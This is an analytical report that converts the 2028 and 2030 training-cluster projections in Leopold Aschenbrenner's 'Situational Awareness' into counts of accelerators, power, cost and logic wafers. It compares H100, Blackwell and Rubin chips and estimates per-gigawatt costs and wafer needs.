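# How Many Chips, Wafers and Memory Stacks the Trillion-Dollar Clusters in "Situational Awareness" Would Need

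## What the essays project, and the terms needed to read it

*Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecasts the course of artificial intelligence over the following decade. He expected the largest computing cluster for training an AI model to grow tenfold every two years. Around 2028 it would have the computing power of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips and draw 10 gigawatts (GW) of power. Around 2030 it would have the computing power of 100 million H100s, draw 100 GW and cost a trillion dollars or more. Making those chips would require silicon wafers, high-speed memory and a packaging step that few companies can perform, and the world's annual output of each is limited. Converting the clusters into wafers and memory stacks shows how much of that output one cluster would take.

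The series runs to 165 pages, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had by then founded an investment firm. His hedge fund, also named Situational Awareness, later bet heavily on memory-chip and data-center companies. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund lost 67% in July 2026 but was still up 80% for the year. Aschenbrenner has therefore had a financial stake in the supply chain he described, though this has no bearing on whether his sums are right. He credited his numbers to public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

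The hardware figures are in one chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, mostly in two tables. Aschenbrenner labelled both "rough back-of-the-envelope" calculations, and wrote that a trillion dollars could well buy about three times as much computing as his table shows (half an order of magnitude more).

### The largest training cluster

A training cluster is a group of accelerators that work together on one AI model. An accelerator is one packaged AI chip as sold. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs; Google and Amazon design their own kinds. The first table lists the biggest cluster at each date, starting with the one OpenAI used to train GPT-4. It gives each cluster's size in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total computing power.

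| Year | Growth over the GPT-4 cluster | Size (H100e) | Cost | Power | Comparable power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | 10x | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | 100x | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam, or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | 1,000x | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
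| ~2030 | 10,000x | ~100 million | $1 trillion+ | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner counts growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. He took his growth rate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which found that the computing used to train the most advanced models had grown by about 0.5 OOM a year for a decade and a half. At that rate, computing grows tenfold every two years, so the table has one row for every two years. The table extends this trend and isn't based on any estimate of what factories can make. He thought a cluster 100 times the size of GPT-4's was "very likely" by the end of 2027, and one 1,000 times the size only plausible.

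The starting row comes from public estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation. Situational Awareness counts an H100 as two to three A100s, which gives roughly 10,000 H100e. Aschenbrenner priced the whole cluster, not three months' rent on it, because a developer also needs the machines for experiments and failed runs. He reached $500 million by two routes:

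- Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour costs about $219 million a year, or $440–660 million over the two to three years he assumed.
- Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, which he doubled because the GPUs are about half the cost of a cluster.

He needed a price trend for the later rows. At 2022 prices, a cluster 10,000 times as large would cost $5 trillion. He assumed that buyers would get about 35% more computing per dollar each year, and wrote that this brings the 2030 cluster to $1 trillion. (The usual measure is FLOP per dollar, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication.) He doubted that the improvement would speed up, because AI chips were already highly specialized, and memory and networking were improving more slowly than the chips.

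To estimate power, Aschenbrenner also assumed a round 1 kilowatt per H100e in every row. An H100 alone draws 700 watts, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates about 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage included. He went below 1,400 watts because he expected some gains in efficiency. The 20% figure comes from dividing the 876 terawatt-hours that a 100 GW cluster would consume running all year by annual US electricity production of about 4,250 terawatt-hours.

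The H100e is a unit of computing power, so 100 million H100e need not mean 100 million chips. The comparison here uses dense 16-bit arithmetic, where 16-bit is a number format common in AI training and "dense" excludes a feature that doubles the headline speed by exploiting zeros in the data. NVIDIA (2022) gave a preliminary figure of about 1,000 trillion such operations a second for the H100, and the shipping chip is rated at 989 trillion. The choice of format also matters because the H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. On the 16-bit measure, NVIDIA put the H100 at 3.2 times the A100, a little above Aschenbrenner's range. That would make the GPT-4 cluster just under 8,000 H100e, which is close enough for a table whose values rise by factors of ten.

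Each row therefore gives the same cluster's size in H100e, power and cost. These three measures may not agree once newer chips replace the H100. For instance, a 100 GW cluster built from chips that do more computing per watt would provide more than 100 million H100e.

### How an accelerator is made

An accelerator starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Chipmakers use wafers for several purposes, and logic wafers carry the circuits that do the arithmetic. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes logic wafers for Nvidia, labels its generations of manufacturing processes 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm, with smaller numbers being more advanced. The H100 uses a "4N" process, which belongs to the 5 nm family despite its name. "Leading-edge output" means the logic wafers made on the most advanced processes, and the total changes a good deal depending on whether it includes 7 nm.

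TSMC makes many copies of a circuit on each logic wafer, which is then cut into pieces called logic dies. The H100 has one large logic die, with an area of 814 mm². Some dies are too flawed to sell, and the share that work is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's estimates of chip components, gives yields of 50–85% for advanced processes, with lower yields for bigger dies. Designers can make some flawed dies usable by switching off the bad parts. The full H100 design has 144 processing units, and the main data-center version runs with 132.

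A logic die also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies. These dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and come from DRAM wafers made in other companies' factories. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacks. An H100 has five stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total.

Packaging joins logic and memory. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them, so TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which has been in production since 2012. According to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*, the manufacturer first makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring, then bonds the dies onto it side by side through tiny metal bumps. The manufacturer then mounts the assembly on a package substrate, which connects it to a circuit board, and seals and tests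 it to complete the accelerator. The interposers are made on separate 300 mm wafers, called packaging wafers, each of which yields several packages.

Packaging has a yield as well, and failures there are expensive because the logic die and the memory go in the bin together. For the version of CoWoS in the H100, Epoch AI estimates that 95–99% of packages survive. Its method for turning a number of accelerators into components comes down to three divisions, given here with memory in gigabytes:

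- Logic wafers = accelerators × dies per accelerator ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- Packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator ÷ packaging yield

Converting a total in H100e starts with dividing it by the H100e that each accelerator supplies, which gives the number of accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that memory and packaging capacity go into the accelerator about eight weeks before the sale. Some of the chips sold in a year therefore come from wafers finished the year before.

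### World investment and chip output

The second table in Situational Awareness covers all AI hardware in the world, including the chips that train new models and those that run finished models for users (inference).

| Year | Annual investment | Accelerator shipments (H100e) | AI power as a share of US electricity production | AI chips as a share of current leading-edge TSMC output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
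| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 4 times current capacity |

"Current" means 2024 throughout, so the last column compares future demand with that year's factories. The electricity column is also only a point of comparison, since not all the data centers would be in the United States.

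Aschenbrenner built this table on a guess that total investment would double each year, more slowly than the largest cluster's threefold growth. He started from Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was then heading for $25 billion a quarter. After allowing for other chipmakers and for the nearly half of data-center spending that goes to things other than chips, he estimated $100–200 billion for 2024. Doubling each year from $150 billion would give $600 billion in 2026, but he wrote $500 billion and quadrupled it every two years from there. As a check, he cited AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market by 2027, which he took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending.

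His shipment figure for 2024 combines about 5 million Nvidia data-center GPUs with chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and others. A minority of the Nvidia GPUs are newer B100s, which count as two or more H100e each. He did not show how he calculated the later shipment figures, which rise roughly in proportion to investment.

A footnote shows how the wafer column was calculated. TSMC could make over 150,000 logic wafers a month at 5 nm, was increasing its 3 nm capacity to 100,000, and had perhaps another 150,000 at 7 nm. Aschenbrenner rounded the total to 400,000. At 35 H100s per wafer, 5–10 million H100e need about 150,000–300,000 wafers a year. That is 3% of annual output at the low end with 7 nm included and 10% at the high end without it, while the table gives 5–10%.

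The cluster table counts a stock, the chips installed and running at one time, while the shipments table counts a flow, the chips sold in one year. In these tables, the largest cluster equals 1–2% of the year's shipments in 2024 and about 10% in 2028. Aschenbrenner expected this share to rise because he thought the field would consolidate to a few leading laboratories.

These are the hardware inputs as he stated them:

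| Input | Stated value |
|---|---|
| All-in power | 1 kW per H100e |
| Improvement in FLOP per dollar | ~35% a year |
| H100s per logic wafer | ~35 |
| TSMC leading-edge output, 7 nm included | ~400,000 logic wafers a month |
| A new TSMC factory | ~$20 billion, for 100,000 logic wafers a month |

The 35 per wafer is a single rounded number, which he did not break down into dies and yield.

### Why Aschenbrenner expected power to run short before chips

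Situational Awareness treats electricity as probably the biggest constraint on supply, and one that already affected the 1 GW and 10 GW clusters. In 2024 a buyer might wait a year for GPUs, but power, land and permits took much longer. Long-term contracts tied up existing power, a large nuclear plant took a decade to build, and total US generation had grown by barely 5% in ten years. Aschenbrenner estimated that natural gas could supply 100 GW with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. He thought the obstacles were climate commitments and slow permitting rather than physical limits. He conceded that the problem would be much easier to solve if developers could spread one training run over a hundred sites.

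Aschenbrenner worried less about logic chips because AI used only a small share of their production. He wrote that all the AI chips of 2024 would almost have been enough for the 2028 cluster, and that a year of TSMC's leading-edge output could supply the 2030 one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) helps explain why a small share leaves room to grow. Phones, PCs and networking gear use the same advanced wafers, so an AI chip designer can get more by outbidding other customers. Packaging and HBM already go almost entirely to AI, so getting more of them requires new capacity.

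Aschenbrenner named CoWoS and HBM as the main near-term limits on GPU production. He still considered them comparatively easy to expand, since TSMC was already building new packaging plants. He expected logic chips to require heavy factory construction later in the decade. TSMC's revenue had roughly doubled in five years, and the company would have to expand at least twice as fast. He pictured dozens of new $20 billion factories, and over $1 trillion of investment once memory, packaging and networking were included. He suspected the biggest obstacle might be that TSMC wouldn't try to expand that fast, because it expected AI demand to grow by "only" 50% a year.

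In a footnote, Aschenbrenner addressed how AI can strain the power supply while using so little of the world's chip output. His explanation, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that most chips sit idle. Smartphones accounted for close to half of leading-edge demand, and a phone chip uses little energy for its wafer area and is idle most of the day. A data-center chip runs near full power around the clock. If TSMC uses the same wafers to make accelerators instead of phone chips, electricity demand jumps without any increase in wafer output.

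That explains the steep climb in power demand, but it doesn't show that power runs out first. In every row of the second table, AI's share of TSMC's 2024 capacity is four or five times its share of US electricity (25% against 5% in 2026, and 100% against 20% in 2028), so chips look like the tighter limit. Aschenbrenner's case that power is the tighter limit has to depend on how quickly each supply can grow and on the difficulty of finding 10 GW for a single site. TSMC doubled in five years, while US generation grew 5% in ten.

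## The size of the cluster by chip count, by power and by cost

The 2030 row of Aschenbrenner's table puts the cluster at 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e), 100 GW and a trillion dollars. No Nvidia chip on sale in 2026 matches all three figures, so the number of accelerators depends on which one is held fixed. With Rubin, Nvidia's newest accelerator, it would take about 25 million units to reach 100 million H100e and about 40 million to use 100 GW, while a trillion dollars would buy only 8 to 13 million. This report calls these the count, power and cost readings.

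### The count reading: 10 million and 100 million H100e

Dividing an accelerator's dense 16-bit speed by the H100's 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) gives the number of H100e it supplies.

Nvidia has released two generations since the H100, Blackwell and Rubin, and both put two large logic dies in each package. A Blackwell's speed depends on its power and cooling. According to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, the B100 runs at only 700 watts so that it fits servers designed for the H100, and reaches 1,750 TFLOP/s. The B200 uses more power and reaches 2,250, and the GB200 reaches 2,500 with liquid cooling. These speeds are equivalent to 1.8, 2.3 and 2.5 H100e. Aschenbrenner counted a B100 as two or more, which was slightly too high.

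Nvidia's product names can make GPU counts ambiguous. According to Epoch AI, a GB200 is strictly a unit with two B200 GPUs and a GB200 NVL72 is a server with 72 B200 GPUs, but people who quote a number of GB200 NVL72 chips usually mean single GPUs. In the tables below, "GB200" means one B200 GPU at the speed it reaches in that server, and "GB300" means the same for the later B300. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that Nvidia first called its 72-package Rubin rack the NVL144 because chief executive Jensen Huang was counting dies, which gives twice as many accelerators as counting packages. Nvidia went back to the name NVL72 in late December 2025.

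The B300 adds no 16-bit speed. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists the GB300 at 2,500 TFLOP/s, the same as the GB200, with improvements in memory and 4-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B300 outside those racks at nine-tenths of the GB300's 4-bit speed, the same ratio as the B200 to the GB200. If the 16-bit speeds keep that ratio, the B300 runs at 2,250 TFLOP/s, like the B200. NVIDIA lists 4,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin.

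| Accelerator | Dense 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | H100e each (calculated) | Accelerators for 10 million H100e | Accelerators for 100 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1.0 | 10 million | 100 million |
| B200, B300 | 2,250 | 2.3 | 4.4 million | 44 million |
| GB200, GB300 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 4.0 million | 40 million |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 4.0 | 2.5 million | 25 million |

These ratios are for 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 runs at 1,979 TFLOP/s and the GB200 at 5,000, so the GB200 is still worth 2.5 H100e. Rubin runs at 17,500 TFLOP/s and is worth 8.8 H100e, more than twice its 16-bit value. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to Nvidia doubling the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, while its additional processing units and faster clock help at every precision. Rubin is therefore 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 in 8-bit and 4-bit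 arithmetic and 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

The 4-bit figures are harder to use because the H100 can't do 4-bit arithmetic. Dividing Rubin's 4-bit speed of 35,000 TFLOP/s by the H100's 8-bit speed gives almost 18 H100e per chip, so 100 million H100e would take fewer than 6 million Rubins. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 TFLOP/s for running trained models. Chu and colleagues explain that a chip gets close to this figure only when the data contain many zeros that it can skip, and report that many engineers doubt this will work well.

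Aschenbrenner's conversions are close to the 16-bit ones, so using 16-bit arithmetic keeps his unit. But it probably understates Rubin's training performance. Epoch AI defines its H100e on 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia projects that a developer could train a very large model in a month with a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s. Rubin's 16-bit speedup alone would cut the number of chips by less than 40%, so Nvidia must be relying on lower-precision formats. On the 8-bit measure, the count reading for 2030 falls from 25 million Rubins to 11 million. Totals in Epoch AI's H100e also don't match 16-bit totals once a cluster includes Rubins.

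### The power reading: 10 GW and 100 GW

Situational Awareness mentions rumors of a cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100e and 1 GW of power, or 0.71 kW per H100e. This is lower than both Aschenbrenner's working figure of 1 kW and SemiAnalysis's 1.4 kW. It is barely more than an H100 draws by itself, so a site full of H100s would not have enough power for cooling and networking. If the rumor was right, the builders must have been planning on newer chips.

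SemiAnalysis now publishes an all-in power figure for each chip. Its *NVIDIA H100 SXM* gives 1.37 kW, close to the older estimate, and its *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87 kW. Its figure for the GB300 is 2.12 kW, which covers the chip, host processor, network cards and a share of the cooling. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100 MW data center holds 40,000 Rubin accelerators, or 2.5 kW each.

| Accelerator | Power of the chip alone | All-in power | All-in power per H100e (calculated) | H100e in 10 GW | H100e in 100 GW |
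|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 1.37 kW | 1.37 kW | 7.3 million | 73 million |
| GB200 | 1.2 kW | 1.87 kW | 0.74 kW | 14 million | 135 million |
| GB300 | 1.4 kW | 2.12 kW | 0.84 kW | 12 million | 119 million |
| Rubin | 1.8–2.3 kW | 2.5 kW | 0.62 kW | 16 million | 162 million |

Most of the gain came from the move from the H100 to the GB200. The GB300 needs more power per H100e than the GB200 because its extra power goes to memory and 4-bit speed, which H100e doesn't measure.

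Rougher estimates for whole sites show a similar trend and extend it back to the A100. In these estimates, 24,000 A100s draw 22 MW, 100,000 H100s draw 150 MW and 400,000 Blackwells draw 900 MW, or about 2.9, 1.5 and 0.9 kW per H100e. The A100 cluster is about the size of the one that trained GPT-4. Aschenbrenner's flat 1 kW gives that cluster 10 MW, less than half the 22 MW estimate.

The Rubin figure is somewhat suspect because it comes from Nvidia, which sells the chip, and assumes that the customer adopts Nvidia's data-center design and a feature called MaxLPS. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin has two default power settings, 1.8 kW for efficiency and 2.3 kW for maximum speed. At the higher setting, an all-in figure of 2.5 kW would leave only 0.2 kW for everything else, so Nvidia is presumably assuming something near the lower one. For both Blackwell versions, SemiAnalysis's all-in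 power figure is a little over 1.5 times the power of the chip. The same ratio would give Rubin 2.7 kW at the lower setting and 3.5 kW at the higher one, or 0.67 to 0.86 kW per H100e on 16-bit arithmetic. Rubin may therefore be no more efficient than the GB200 on 16-bit arithmetic, but it is clearly more efficient on 8-bit arithmetic, at about 0.28 kW per H100e even if the chip needs 2.5 kW.

Epoch AI's method gives higher figures for Blackwell. It multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses at the biggest cloud companies' sites, or by 1.4 at other sites. The result is 2.5 to 2.9 kW per GB200, or 1.0 to 1.2 kW per H100e. Epoch AI estimates the peak load a site must be able to supply, which may explain part of the gap with SemiAnalysis. At the lower figure, 100 GW of GB200s would supply almost exactly 100 million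 H100e, as in Aschenbrenner's table.

At Nvidia's figure of 2.5 kW per chip, 10 GW would power 4 million Rubins and 100 GW would power 40 million. At 3.5 kW, they would power 2.9 million and 29 million, still more than the count reading requires. Aschenbrenner wrote that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more computing from it. The power reading is therefore closer to his intention than the count reading, as long as someone can pay for 100 GW.

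### The cost reading: a trillion dollars

The first row of Aschenbrenner's table lists a $500 million cluster that draws 10 MW, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The last lists a "$1T+" cluster that draws 100 GW, or at least $10 billion per gigawatt. The cost per gigawatt falls because he expected computing to get cheaper and held power per H100e constant. The rows in between are too vague to show a trend, since "hundreds of billions" for 10 GW could mean anything from $10 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt.

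Published estimates of what a gigawatt costs run from about $30 billion to $50 billion. An early one, in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, allows about $20 billion for the chips and $10 billion for the building and its equipment. Epoch AI also estimates about $30 billion per gigawatt, based on all the power the site can draw. Its main figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, excluding power for cooling, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of servers. That looks like the same estimate on a narrower base, since Epoch AI assumes that all computing equipment draws 1.14 times as much power as the AI servers alone, and $44 billion divided by 1.14 is nearly $39 billion. The essays' 100 GW is power for the whole site, so the comparable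 figure is $30 billion per gigawatt.

More recent figures are higher. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate from Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers.

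| Estimate | Cost per GW | What $1 trillion buys (calculated) | Cost of 100 GW (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays' 2030 row | $10 billion | 100 GW | $1 trillion |
| Asterisk | $30 billion | 33 GW | $3 trillion |
| Epoch AI, whole site | $30 billion | 33 GW | $3 trillion |
| Foxconn, for Rubin | $47 billion | 21 GW | $4.7 trillion |
| Patel | $50 billion | 20 GW | $5 trillion |

An informal estimate of $4 billion for a 150 MW cluster implies $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy 37 GW.

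SemiAnalysis's estimate of the cost of a Rubin is a rough check on the higher figures. Chu and colleagues put the capital cost at $3.28 per GPU per hour over a four-year life, for one configuration that a big cloud company might buy. Four years is 35,040 hours, so each GPU costs about $115,000. A gigawatt holds 400,000 Rubins at Nvidia's 2.5 kW each, for a total of $46 billion. The total would be somewhat lower if the hourly figure includes the cost of borrowing, and only $33 billion if each Rubin needs 3.5 kW. The check isn't independent of Patel, who co-wrote the article.

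It isn't clear how much of a data center the $50 billion covers. Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026) that the usual $40–50 billion pays for the computing equipment but not the building or the power plant. Adding Epoch AI's $12 billion for construction would bring a gigawatt to about $62 billion, so a trillion dollars would buy 16 GW. A power plant would add less. Aschenbrenner allowed $1 billion per gigawatt for gas plants, while Asterisk cites an Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a plant big enough to run a 1 GW data center.

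In the same interview, Patel said that an industry adding 100 GW a year would spend $7–10 trillion a year, compared with $5 trillion at the usual price. The larger figure includes buildings and turbines for even larger additions in later years, so $5 trillion is the better estimate for a single 100 GW cluster.

None of these estimates comes close to $10 billion per gigawatt, and there is little sign that prices are falling toward it. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so it applies one price per gigawatt to every chip generation. Patel's $50 billion for 2026 matches the figure that Aschenbrenner's table implies for 2022.

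The cost of owning and running the chips shows why a gigawatt can stay expensive while computing gets cheaper. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimate that cost, including electricity and the data center, at $1.84 an hour for each GB200, $2.36 for each GB300 and $3.57 for each Rubin. For the H100, SemiAnalysis gives $1.17 at a big cloud company.

| Accelerator | Cost per hour | Cost per 16-bit H100e-hour (calculated) |
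|---|---|---|
| H100 | $1.17 | $1.17 |
| GB200 | $1.84 | $0.73 |
| GB300 | $2.36 | $0.93 |
| Rubin | $3.57 | $0.88 |

Each new accelerator costs more than the last. On 16-bit arithmetic, only the GB200 brought a clear saving, and an hour of Rubin computing costs more than an hour of the GB200's. On 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin's cost drops to about $0.40 per H100e-hour, roughly a third of the H100's. Computing is getting cheaper for buyers who can use low precision, but the cost per gigawatt is not falling.

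### Accelerators under each reading

Sizing the 2028 cluster by cost requires a price, which the table gives only as "hundreds of billions". The figures below use $300 billion, about midway between $100 billion and $1 trillion on a logarithmic scale. The ranges in the cost columns come from costs of $30–50 billion per gigawatt, so $300 billion buys 6–10 GW and $1 trillion buys 20–33 GW. All entries are in millions of accelerators, calculated from the 16-bit speeds and all-in power figures above, with Rubin at 2.5 kW.

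| Accelerator | 2028, by count (10 million H100e) | 2028, by power (10 GW) | 2028, by cost ($300 billion) | 2030, by count (100 million H100e) | 2030, by power (100 GW) | 2030, by cost ($1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | 7.3 | 4.4–7.3 | 100 | 73 | 15–24 |
| GB200 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 3.2–5.3 | 40 | 53 | 11–18 |
| GB300 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.8–4.7 | 40 | 47 | 9–16 |
| Rubin | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.4–4.0 | 25 | 40 | 8–13 |

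For 2028, the chip count, power and cost roughly agree on a cluster of between 2.4 and 4 million accelerators, if they are Rubins. Rubin is a reasonable chip to assume because Patel expects Nvidia to be shipping it in very high volume by 2027. The agreement depends on the cluster costing $300 billion. Aschenbrenner also called it a "$100B+" project, and $100 billion would buy only 0.8–1.3 million Rubins.

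Sizing the 2030 cluster by power gives three to five times as many Rubins as sizing it by cost. All 40 million Rubins in the power-based count would cost $3–5 trillion. A trillion dollars would buy 32–54 million H100e, a third to a half of the projected computing. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic, the same money would buy 71–118 million H100e, in line with the table, and the chips would need only 20–33 GW.

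Rubin is also a conservative choice for 2030, when Nvidia should have newer chips on sale. Ibarra and colleagues regard Rubin as a fairly small step from Blackwell but describe its planned successor, Feynman, as a completely new design. A faster chip would reduce the number of accelerators in the count reading. Its effect on the power and cost readings would depend on how much power each chip draws, since both start from a number of gigawatts.

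## How many logic wafers the cluster would use

A logic wafer has room for about 63 dies the size of the H100's. Aschenbrenner assumed each wafer supplies 35 H100s, so 10 million H100s would take about 286,000 wafers and 100 million would take about 2.9 million. The number of wafers is harder to estimate for Rubin. Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt implies 6.1 million for a 100 GW cluster, but it seems to include many wafers for chips other than the accelerators.

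### Dies per wafer

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 70,686 mm². That is almost 87 times the area of the H100 die, which *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* gives as 814 mm². But dies are rectangular, and any that overlap the wafer's round edge are useless. A standard approximation subtracts these partial dies, where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die:

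Whole dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

For the H100, that is 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. Larger dies waste more of the wafer at its edge, so the H100 loses 27% of the wafer there, while a 100 mm² die would lose about 9%. Epoch AI also treats the outer 3 mm of the wafer as unusable, which cuts the usable diameter to 294 mm and the H100 count to 60.

Nvidia can't make the die much bigger. The machine that prints the circuits exposes at most 26 by 33 mm at a time, according to Patel, so no die can exceed 858 mm². Readly (2024) regards anything above 800 mm² as effectively at the limit. To make a faster accelerator, Nvidia has to fit more computing into the same area or put more dies in each package, and every extra die uses more of a wafer.

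### Yield, and the figure of 35 H100s per wafer

Thirty-five good H100s per wafer is a yield of 56% if the wafer holds 63 dies, or 58% if it holds 60. Epoch AI's range of yields for advanced processes, 50–85%, would give 31 to 53 good dies out of 63. The H100's yield is probably toward the low end because its die is so large.

Larger dies are more likely to have flaws. In a simple model where flaws land at random, the share of dies without any is e⁻ⁿ, where n is the average number of flaws per die. If 56% of H100 dies are flawless, n is 0.59, which is about 0.07 flaws per square centimeter. At that density, 93% of 100 mm² dies would be flawless.

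But Nvidia doesn't need flawless dies. It can switch off 12 of the H100's processing units, and the chip has other parts to spare, so a flaw in one of them need not ruin the die. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* lists 60 MB of cache and six memory stacks for the full design. The version Nvidia sells has five stacks and, according to the company, 50 MB of cache.

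With an average of 0.59 flaws per die, about a third of all dies would have exactly one flaw. If Nvidia could rescue every one of those, a wafer would supply 55 good dies instead of 35, but some parts of the chip have no spare, so it couldn't rescue them all. Aschenbrenner didn't say whether his 35 counts only flawless dies or every die that Nvidia can sell. If it counts only flawless dies, it looks too low as an estimate of the dies Nvidia could sell. If it counts every die that Nvidia can sell, it implies about two and a half times as many flaws.

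Some of the rescued dies also provide less computing power than one H100e. Nvidia sells a version of the H100 with only 114 units running, according to Wccftech. On Nvidia's data sheet, the PCIe version of the H100 has 76% of the main version's 16-bit speed.

### The clusters built from H100s

The H100 has one logic die, so apart from packaging losses, Epoch AI's formula reduces to the number of H100s divided by the good dies per wafer.

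| Good H100s per wafer | Share of 63 dies | Logic wafers for 10 million H100s | Logic wafers for 100 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (Aschenbrenner) | 56% | 286,000 | 2.9 million |
| 45 | 71% | 222,000 | 2.2 million |
| 50 | 79% | 200,000 | 2.0 million |

Packaging losses would add 1–5% to these totals at Epoch AI's packaging yields, unless the figure of 35 good dies per wafer already allows for them. The uncertainty about die yield matters more, since getting 50 good dies per wafer instead of 35 would reduce the number of wafers needed by 30%.

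### Logic wafers per gigawatt of Rubin

In his March 2026 interview, Patel said a gigawatt of Rubin takes about 55,000 logic wafers at 3 nm and another 6,000 at 5 nm. At that rate, 10 GW would take 610,000 wafers and 100 GW would take 6.1 million. At his price of $50 billion per gigawatt, a trillion dollars would buy 20 GW, which would take 1.2 million wafers.

The wafers are a small part of that price. Epoch AI's median estimates are $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one, so the wafers for a gigawatt would cost about $1.2 billion. If TSMC doubled its prices, a gigawatt would cost only 2–4% more.

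Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers is much too high for the accelerators alone. At the density NVIDIA lists, a gigawatt holds 400,000 Rubins, each with two large logic dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each die at around 800 mm², close to the size of the H100's. If TSMC also gets 35 good dies from each wafer, the 800,000 dies would take about 23,000 wafers, less than half of Patel's figure.

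He didn't say what else he was counting, but Rubin systems contain plenty of other 3 nm silicon. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists the Vera processor that runs alongside the GPUs, the switches that connect them, and chips that process signals in the optical links. Each rack of 72 Rubins has 36 Vera processors and, according to Chu and colleagues, 36 NVLink switches, which carry data between the GPUs in a rack. Vera's main die is about as large as the printing machine allows. Nvidia puts 91 processor cores on it and uses 88, again to allow for flaws. Chu and colleagues don't give the size of the switch, so the estimate below assumes it is as large as Vera's main die, which makes the estimate an upper limit.

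| 3 nm silicon in a gigawatt of Rubin | Dies | Logic wafers at 35 good dies each |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, main dies | 800,000 | 22,900 |
| Vera, main die | 200,000 | 5,700 |
| NVLink switch | 200,000 | up to 5,700 |
| Total | 1.2 million | up to 34,300 |
| Patel's figure | – | 55,000 |

That leaves at least 21,000 wafers to explain. Some must go to the optical links and the Ethernet switches that connect racks. Rubin and Vera also have small additional dies, called chiplets, that handle their connections and may use some of the 5 nm wafers.

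Another possibility is that yields at 3 nm are lower. For this to account for the whole gap, TSMC would have to be getting only 22 good dies from each wafer, or 35% of 63, which is well below Epoch AI's range.

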